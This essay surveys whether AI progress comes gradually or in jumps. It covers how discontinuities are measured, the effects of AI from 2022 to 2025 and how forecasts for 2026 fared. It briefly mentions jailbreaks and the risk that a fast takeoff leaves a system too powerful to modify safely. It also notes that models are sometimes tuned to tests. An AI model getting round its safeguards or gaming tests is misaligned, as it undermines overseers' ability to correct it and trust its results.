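# Does AI progress come gradually or in sudden jumps?

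## What would count as a jump in AI progress?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly, and their effects on work, science, security and politics have grown. Some observers see steady improvement, with each system somewhat better than the last, while others see long quiet stretches followed by leaps. They disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they measure different things and use words like "sudden" and "fast" for several different patterns.

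### Capability and consequence

A capability is something an AI system can do under test conditions, while a consequence is a change that AI causes outside the laboratory, for instance in hiring, medicine or crime. If a company builds a model that drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, law firms may still hire as many juniors as before for years, because they have to buy the system, learn where it fails and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

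The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its impact on society, since benefits and risks arise only when people use AI. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes some of the links in that chain. Developers sometimes tune models to tests in ways that carry over poorly to real work, people need time to fit AI into their routines, and researchers need more time to collect data on the results. The consequences of a gain in capability therefore tend to come late, and good evidence about them takes even longer to arrive.

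Measured capability and practical effects can change separately, as programming shows. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR compiles the best-known version. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of how much AI speeds up programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a heavily caveated 20% gain. Yet a few programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand. The horizon stayed on trend through that change in working habits, so nobody could have used it to date the change.

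Definitions of gradual AI progress can mix improvement in the technology with its economic effects. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Paul Christiano as expecting a gradual takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition measures economic effects, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years but barely affect the economy until it was nearly powerful enough to transform it. Output would then rise abruptly even though the technology had improved gradually.

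### Fast and discontinuous

AI progress can be very fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Progress in the model is extraordinarily fast but smooth throughout. Conversely, slow progress is discontinuous if it arrives through surprising breakthroughs, according to a textbook by the AI safety centre CeSIA.

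Many writers call a smooth takeoff "slow", which confuses smoothness with speed. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sudden one, because AI starts helping with AI research early on instead of only near the end.

The term "continuous" also has a problem, which is that companies release models one at a time, so every record of AI progress shows steps if one looks closely enough. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the real dispute is over how closely future progress will resemble past progress. This framing is more useful than asking whether progress is smooth, because we can measure how far progress departs from a prediction.

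### Sizing a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that lands far above the level that the earlier trend led people to expect. The research group AI Impacts, which collected cases of abrupt progress from the history of technology, expresses the size of one in years of earlier progress. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to this:

jump in years = (new result − level on the old trend) ÷ old yearly rate

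Suppose the best score on a test was 100 in 2020 and rose by 10 points a year, reaching 130 in 2023. The trend predicts 140 for 2024, but that year a company releases a product that scores 190. This is a five-year jump, because the product is 50 points above trend and the old rate would not have produced a score of 190 until 2029. If later products again add 10 points a year, the jump has raised the level of performance without changing the rate of progress.

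A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. For example, the best score might rise by 20 points a year from 2023 onward, instead of 10, without any product standing out in 2024.

| Year | Old trend | Five-year jump in 2024 | Rate doubles from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 2024 | 140 | 190 | 150 |
| 2025 | 150 | 200 | 170 |
| 2026 | 160 | 210 | 190 |
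| 2027 | 170 | 220 | 210 |
| 2028 | 180 | 230 | 230 |
| 2029 | 190 | 240 | 250 |

Both histories reach 230 in 2028, so someone who checked the scores only in 2023 and 2028 could not tell them apart. People living through the jump would see one surprisingly large rise, followed by progress at the old rate. If the rate doubled instead, no single year would beat expectations by more than 10 points, but by 2029 the scores would be higher than after the jump, and the gap would keep widening.

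The calculation also allows for the years that have passed. If the invented score stayed at 130 from 2023 to 2027 and then rose to 180 in 2028, the size of the jump would be zero, because the old line also gives 180 for 2028. A sudden rise that only catches up with the old trend after a lull is not a discontinuity in this sense.

AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and it calls a jump "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it clear. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI, because the AI measures now in common use go back less than ten years. A jump of two or three years would already be a big event by the field's standards.

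Jumps and trend breaks often occur together. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft's 1956 flight put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and average gains rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a similar pattern in AI in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On three of the four measures it examined, reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) brought a one-off rise and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. On the fourth, a single straight line fitted best.

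A jump is visible at once, but a trend break takes several results to establish, since one good result may be luck. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprises in a row before it treats faster growth as the new normal. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses a more formal procedure. For every release date with at least three models on each side, it fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then compares the two lines with a single line through all the models. It places the break at the date where using two lines improves the fit most, which was in December 2025 for one of its scores. Simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggest that, with plentiful data, analysts could detect a doubling in the rate of AI progress about three months after it began.

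### The choice of measure

All of these calculations depend on which trend the analyst fits to past data. The invented scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130 fit a gain of 10 points a year exactly, but they also come close to growth of 9% a year. If the trend is 9% growth, the product that scored 190 is only about 3.3 years ahead, not five. The choice of trend can make a much larger difference in real cases. AI Impacts calculates that the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if one expects exponential growth, in which the percentage gain stays constant, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage gain keeps rising.

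Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on hindsight. Steamships had been cutting the time of an Atlantic crossing for decades when aircraft arrived, and *Description vs simulated prediction* explains that nobody could then tell whether the improvement was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, which makes the first non-stop transatlantic flight a jump of about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster at the time who assumed exponential progress would have been wrong by much less. The length of the period considered matters too. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits one hyperbolic curve, but that the industrial revolution still seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

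Most measures of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Equal differences in score are not necessarily equal differences in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. This could reflect a broad advance in mathematics or a single new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

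The same progress can look sudden on a linear scale and gradual on a logarithmic one. Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. Lewis notes that, measured in minutes, this one step was a greater advance than all earlier progress combined. A logarithmic scale counts doublings instead, and the step was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly eight between a one-minute task and a 293-minute one. Neither scale is the correct one. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI has units that reliably stand for equal amounts of ability, so these measures are much safer to use for judging whether one model is better than another than for judging how much better it is.

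Rank avoids the problem of units but doesn't show how large a jump is. In the invented example, the product that scores 190 takes first place, but so would one that scored 131. Lewis adds that rank depends on how companies schedule their releases. A company with a much stronger model could release it once and move the record up one place, or release a hundred small upgrades on the way to it, which would look like a burst of progress.

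Measuring progress in terms of money can also change whether it looks like a jump. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in energy released per unit of weight. They brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence for this is weak. For AI, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because what customers will pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement. But these measures track the effects of AI progress, and they give different results. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment have been hard to find. A claim that AI "jumped" can therefore be checked only if it specifies a measure, a scale and a starting date.

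### Tides and waves

Much of the imagery in this debate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he imagined human skills as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Growing computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. By the late 1990s it had covered the lowlands, where computers had replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills. At the rate of progress then, Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

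The water in this picture rises steadily, but the ground is uneven, so a small rise can cover a strip of hillside or a whole plain. The water also hasn't always risen at the same speed. According to Moravec, the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed near one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, even as computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. The power available to AI programs then doubled yearly and reached 500 million instructions per second by 1998. This was a trend break without a jump, and the figures for computers in general would not have shown it.

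*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of workplace tasks, distinguishes two patterns of AI progress and finds more support for rising tides. A rising tide is broad, continuous improvement across many tasks at once. A crashing wave is a rapid change from near-total failure to near-total success on a narrow group of tasks. On a chart of success rate against task length, a rising tide appears as a gently sloping line that moves up along its whole length with each generation of models. Crashing waves appear as a steep drop that moves toward longer tasks, so workers whose tasks lie just beyond the drop see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. The drop may move at a steady speed, so a crashing wave is not necessarily a discontinuity in AI as a whole. A rising tide can also be fast.

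Whether progress is gradual or sudden matters mainly because it affects how much warning people get. With gradual progress, weaker systems come before stronger ones, so *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that serious problems would appear before the most powerful systems exist. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect a rising tide of AI progress to be predictable enough to give policymakers time to adapt. That time helps only those who use it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an institution that waits for progress to level off will face larger changes with less time to make them if the trend continues. A jump offers no weaker version to learn from, so any preparation has to be in place beforehand. Even smooth progress can have nearly the same effect if it is very fast. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.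 Developers can patch these one by one while systems improve slowly, but in a fast takeoff they might have to find and fix all of them before release, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the fixes were ready.

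## How did the consequences of AI build up from 2022 to 2025?

How much warning people get from a new AI system depends partly on how long after its release its effects appear. Between November 2022 and the end of 2025, this delay ranged from a week for share prices to almost three years for detailed evidence about young people's jobs.

### 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could now ask a language model for explanations, drafts or code in ordinary conversation. Programmers had been able to pay for access to OpenAI's earlier models since 2020, so the release changed who could use the technology more than what it could do.

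The public took up ChatGPT almost at once. It had 57 million users by the end of December and probably reached 100 million monthly users by the end of January, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2023). TikTok needed about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. The figures are estimates that the bank UBS made using web traffic data (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters).

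Programmers soon changed where they looked for help. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT's release than before it. This comparison can't rule out that the site was already in decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) offers better evidence because it compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was worse at. Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to both groups.

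AI-assisted writing took a few months longer to appear. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) uses statistical patterns in large collections of text to estimate how much was written with AI. By late 2024 the share was about 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies and up to 24% in corporate press releases. A longer account of the same research, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), finds that AI use in both first surged three or four months after ChatGPT's release, and in job advertisements after about five months.

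In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes human-level performance on most of the professional and academic exams OpenAI tried, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass. That ranking was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Eric Martínez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written sections it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. These rankings don't measure how much of a lawyer's job GPT-4 could do, and its effect on the professions is hard to separate from the spread of chatbots that year.

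### 2024

The main advances of 2024 were in reasoning. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists an AI silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, among the milestones of that July. Two Google DeepMind systems earned it by solving four of the six problems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model.

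Most people's use of AI changed much less. Epoch AI notes in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (December 2025) that more than a year after o1 appeared, only a small fraction of ChatGPT users regularly turned on its reasoning functions. In an Epoch AI poll of Americans who had used AI in the previous week, 58% had used it to look up information and 32% for help with writing. Reasoning models were more capable, but earlier chatbots could already do much of what these people wanted.

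ChatGPT's audience kept growing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and the company reported 300 million in December 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

### 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on many tests and that anyone could download. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American history at the time, as investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The share price recovered within months. R1 did little to extend what the best models could do, since o1 was already on sale, but it made similar abilities much cheaper and more widely available.

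Coding agents also spread that year. These are AI systems that can read and edit code, run tests and correct their own mistakes without instructions at each step. METR (2026) saw programmers on open-source projects take up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex throughout 2025. In July, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, this time in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

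The same agents proved useful to criminals and spies. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a larger operation, which it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The model sometimes invented login details that didn't work, however. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check these estimates. It had detected the campaign only about seven months after Claude Code's first public release.

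By October 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Altman (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025).

| Release or result | What became possible | What changed outside the laboratory | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone could put a language model to use in conversation | About 100 million monthly users; less activity on Stack Overflow; AI text in complaints and press releases | Two months for users, three to five for writing |
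| GPT-4, March 2023 | Passing scores on many professional exams | Hard to separate from the general spread of chatbots | Unclear |
| Olympiad silver and o1, July to September 2024 | Longer chains of reasoning | Few ChatGPT users regularly turned reasoning on | Over a year |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Cheap reasoning in a downloadable model | Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day | One week |
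| Coding agents, from February 2025 | Multi-step programming with little supervision | Wider use by programmers; largely automated hacking | About seven months for the largest reported attack |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Contest proofs in ordinary language | Little beyond mathematics by the end of the year | Unclear |

### A slowdown among programmers

The number of users doesn't show whether AI helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made the best-known early attempt to measure this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer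 could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

By contrast, an earlier trial by Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But those engineers all did the same task, set by the researchers, while METR's programmers worked on large projects they already knew very well, which left AI less to add. Becker and colleagues did not conclude that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

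METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the margins of error run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

The true gain was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers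 more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Surveys suggest a larger gain, though they are less reliable. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. In March 2025, METR's own trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

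### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed early study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), examined whether companies had stopped hiring young people for work that AI can do. It used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and included only employers with records for every month since January 2021, which left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and followed employment in each group by age.

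Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, with no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. The number of software developers in this age group fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and September 2025. The 16% figure comes from comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so a company that cut all hiring equally could not have produced it. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, reported a decline of 13%.

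In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. It had fallen by 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This measure is simpler than the earlier ones, so the figures of 13%, 16% and 19% don't form a trend. On the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It opened because companies hired fewer young people, and there was no sign of more dismissals or resignations. The revision also found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

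Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Adjusting for rising interest rates, a popular alternative explanation, barely changes the result. But in a comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, adjusting for the share of workers with degrees shrinks the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else hurt young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2 points in a large national government survey, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

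The timing raises a further doubt. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their lead over other occupations peaked around mid-2020. It then fell by about 13 points by November 2022, returning to its pre-pandemic level, and by another 17 points by June 2026. The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so there is no obvious break in the trend when AI became widely available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have stopped once the lead was gone, but the decline continued for more than three years. That is a good reason to think something new was holding back hiring, and AI is a plausible candidate, but the data can't show when its influence began.

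Other studies also disagree with each other. The 2025 version of the payroll study cites research on LinkedIn data from the United States and Britain that also found fewer entry-level jobs in work exposed to AI. It also cites a Danish study that found hardly any effect on pay or hours.

### Steps and slopes

Public attention and share prices changed suddenly. ChatGPT went from nothing to about 100 million users in two months, and DeepSeek's model unsettled the stock market within a week. Neither release came with a comparable jump in what the best systems could do. Predictions about AI in 2025 also did very badly when they were based on people's feelings about the technology, according to Piper's review in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025).

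Use grew much more evenly after the initial rush. ChatGPT's weekly users tripled in the 13 months to December 2024 and grew about 2.7-fold in the next ten months, both close to tripling every year. The growth looks more dramatic in absolute numbers, with 200 million people added in the first period and 500 million in the second. Spending followed a similar course. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing 4.3-fold a year. That trend pointed to about $21 billion by the end of December, and the actual figure in mid-December was $19 billion.

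Skill also seems to build up gradually. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer. Output hardly moved when the company announced the goal, but it rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target only in April 2026. Part of the later gain may reflect better models, but the study still finds a 1.5-fold increase after adjusting for everything that changed for all developers in the same month. Ordinary users also do more with AI over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after joining than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

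"Steady accumulation" therefore fairly describes total use and revenue from late 2023 onward, but not many of the trends within those totals. AI-assisted writing surged in 2023 and seemed to level off by 2024, though people may have become better at hiding it. The share of American voters who used AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% in the second half of 2025. Worldwide use kept climbing because of growth elsewhere, notably in India, where daily ChatGPT users increased sevenfold in a year.

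Clark argues more broadly for steady growth, saying that the exam results, medals and other milestones all come from one technology that improves fairly predictably as companies put more computing power and data into it. The milestones alone are weak evidence for this, because a list of successes leaves out the quiet periods between them and Clark's company sells the technology. The figures for users and revenue are better evidence, though they measure how far AI has spread rather than how much it has changed people's lives.

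Steady growth at this speed can still feel sudden. If the number of users triples every year, about two-thirds of users at any time weren't using the product a year earlier.

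## Why did some expect no pause in 2026, and what happened?

In the autumn of 2025 many people who followed AI closely expected progress to slow. Reasoning models had raised hopes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. But over the year forecasters on the website Metaculus moved its expected arrival from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

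The mood changed again within weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, and in December many programmers discovered that it could complete sizeable projects with little help. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October but compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later.

Most forecasts for 2026 were made around this time. Those who expected no pause argued that companies had already ordered the computers that would keep models improving, that earlier predictions of a plateau had failed, and that people were not yet making full use of the models already on sale. If the last claim was right, the effects of AI would keep growing even if the models stopped improving.

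### The case for no pause

AI companies have to commit to computing capacity years before they use it, as Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, explained in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. OpenAI's capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualized revenue grew at almost the same rate, from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that the five largest builders of data centres would spend over $500 billion in 2026, after $241 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. His colleague Kai Williams predicted that the first gigawatt-scale clusters of AI chips would start operating early in the year.

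Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that extra computing power reliably makes AI models more capable. METR's time horizon and the computing power behind AI both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If spending on computing also produces better algorithms, as they assume, then the horizon must grow in proportion to computing power. Steady growth in the supply of chips therefore implies steady progress, and a shortage would slow it. They doubted that the supply could keep growing at the same rate until 2030.

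A second reason to expect no pause was that earlier predictions of one had failed. Wiblin observed in January that companies scale up one method until the returns shrink and then find another. They first trained models on more and more text, then used human feedback to make them helpful, then trained them to reason. The returns from each method diminished, but overall progress continued and even seemed to speed up. Wiblin admitted that nobody knew whether the companies would find another method in time. This is the argument's weakness, because a pause could still happen after several failed predictions of one.

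The prediction of a slowdown soon failed again. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth was about to level off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) shows that the next model released already exceeded the predicted curve.

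The claim that users had yet to absorb AI's existing abilities came mostly from people who sell AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. As evidence, OpenAI reported that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote of a "model overhang" in a New Year post, according to Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026*. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo made closing the gap OpenAI's aim for the year.

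Independent evidence supported this view. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that only about 10% of firms used AI regularly in late 2025, according to Faster, Please!'s *The pause before the gale* (2026). The journalist Shakeel Hashim, who also had no product to sell, wrote in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) that he had heard for years, but not believed, that AI would transform the world even if development stopped that day. He changed his mind after using Opus 4.5 over Christmas, and predicted that talk of an AI slowdown would be over by the end of 2026.

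### The case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the most precise argument on the other side. Reasoning models beat their predecessors because developers give them extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer, and because they write much longer chains of thought before they reply. A company pays for the training once, but it pays for the longer chains of thought every time someone asks a question.

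In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord worked out how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer reasoning. He compared Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's test scores against output length, which gave a rising line, and then measured how far the earlier model fell below that line at its own, shorter output length. This gap is the benefit of training alone, and the rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

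| Test | Gain from training (percentage points) | Gain from longer thinking (percentage points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as before, so they cost about 30 times as much. Wiblin concluded that the gain would not repeat in 2026. Companies could go from almost no thinking to a minute of it, but the world did not have enough chips to go on to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary questions. More training was a poor substitute for more thinking. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking.

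Ord's percentages come from one pair of models made by one company. He also noted that companies had started with so little reinforcement learning that they could increase it 10 or even 100 times before they doubled the total cost of training a model. His argument therefore allowed for some further gains in 2026, though at a rising cost.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) challenged the idea of an overhang. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, and argued that an AI with the abilities of a skilled employee should be even easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. If businesses still weren't using AI much outside programming, Patel thought the most likely explanation was that AI couldn't do the work.

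Patel thought AI lacked the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that his field could easily train a model to do that. Patel didn't dispute this, but he argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a normal working day involves a hundred such judgements, many of them new. He thought nobody would build a training programme for every one, whereas a person can learn them from a little feedback. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn this way as well as people do.

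Patel and OpenAI agreed that people got less out of AI than its test scores would suggest, but they disagreed about the cause. The cause matters for forecasting because AI's effects will grow even without better models if users are slow to change their habits, but not if the models are missing something.

Business customers gave the sceptics more reasons for doubt. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), an executive at the messaging company Slack predicted "the year of the lonely agent", when firms would set up hundreds of agents per employee and leave most of them idle. AT&T's chief data officer explained that an agent breaks a problem into many steps and has to get every one right. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

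In *AI in 2026*, the investor David Cahn (2025) predicted a "Year of Delays", in which new computers for AI might arrive late. The chipmaker TSMC had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its investment by only 10%. Data centres take about two years to build, and the generators, cooling units and skilled workers they need were in short supply. Cahn also expected forecasts of AGI to slip, but he saw no delay in adoption, because start-ups selling AI products were growing faster than ever.

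### What the models did

AI capabilities grew faster than most of these forecasters expected. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who soon afterwards joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Nobody can check either forecast, because by July the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

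The rising cost of thinking was less of an obstacle than Ord's work had suggested. Redwood Research's *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* (2026) reports that, for the longest tasks models could complete half the time, running a model cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same work. That ratio had not risen as the tasks grew longer. Models were using more computing power largely because people were giving them bigger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Wiblin, who had relied on Ord's argument in January, partly withdrew it in July.

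Both results can be true, because Ord examined why scores had risen on a fixed test, while Redwood Research looked at tasks that grew along with the models. The second comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to use an AI system or a person, though it covers only the software tasks in METR's collection.

Patel's point fared better. Agents became useful to programmers without any visible progress in learning on the job, which Wiblin counted as a surprise. But they still did badly at jobs that can't be specified in advance. The company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from about $18,000 to $2,000. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) reports that the philosopher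 Nick Bostrom compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

The forecast that missed by the most came from OpenAI, which had unusually good information. In November 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By May 2026, one of OpenAI's own models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. By November, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, and produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The more significant discoveries came at least a year earlier than OpenAI expected.

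| Forecast for 2026 | Made by | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A time horizon of 24 hours | Cotra | Probably too low, but METR ran out of hard enough tasks |
| "Very small discoveries" by AI | OpenAI | Far too low |
| No AI-written paper good enough for a top mathematics or theory journal | Cotra | Almost certainly wrong |
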